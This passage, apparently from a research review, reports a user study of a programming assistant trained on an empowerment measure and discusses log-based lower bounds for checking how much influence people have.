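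The 18 participants then worked on one of two programming problems with a trained assistant and with an untrained one limited to short suggestions. They did not know which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. In a pilot study, people had preferred a threshold of 4, which lets the assistant write text to which the model gives a probability of only 6%. The threshold used with the simulated programmer was much stricter, at 0.32, so the simulation may have been a poor guide to how much people want an assistant to write.

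These results show that people can benefit from an assistant trained on an empowerment measure without any recordings of people. But the problems were short competition exercises, and Ellis and colleagues expect that everyday code may need a more robust model in place of $\hat{\pi}$.

None of these studies compared the influence that a human model predicted with the influence people had in the same situations. The formulas imply that an assistant would seek out unfamiliar situations because a clone guesses there, or avoid good ones because a clone is overconfident, but neither effect has appeared in an experiment. To test this, a researcher could train an assistant on a clone's effective empowerment, record people working with that assistant, and recompute the measure from their actions.

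Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial check that uses only logs. They prove a lower bound on influence, calculated from how often people achieved what they were after and how many of the possible goals a session fulfills on average. With four equally likely goals, 90% success and one goal fulfilled per session, people had at least 1.37 bits of influence. The check requires knowing what each person was after, and because it gives only a lower bound, it could catch a clone that understates influence but not one that overstates it. However, an assistant trained with a clone that understates influence avoids the situations in which the mistake would show up in the logs.
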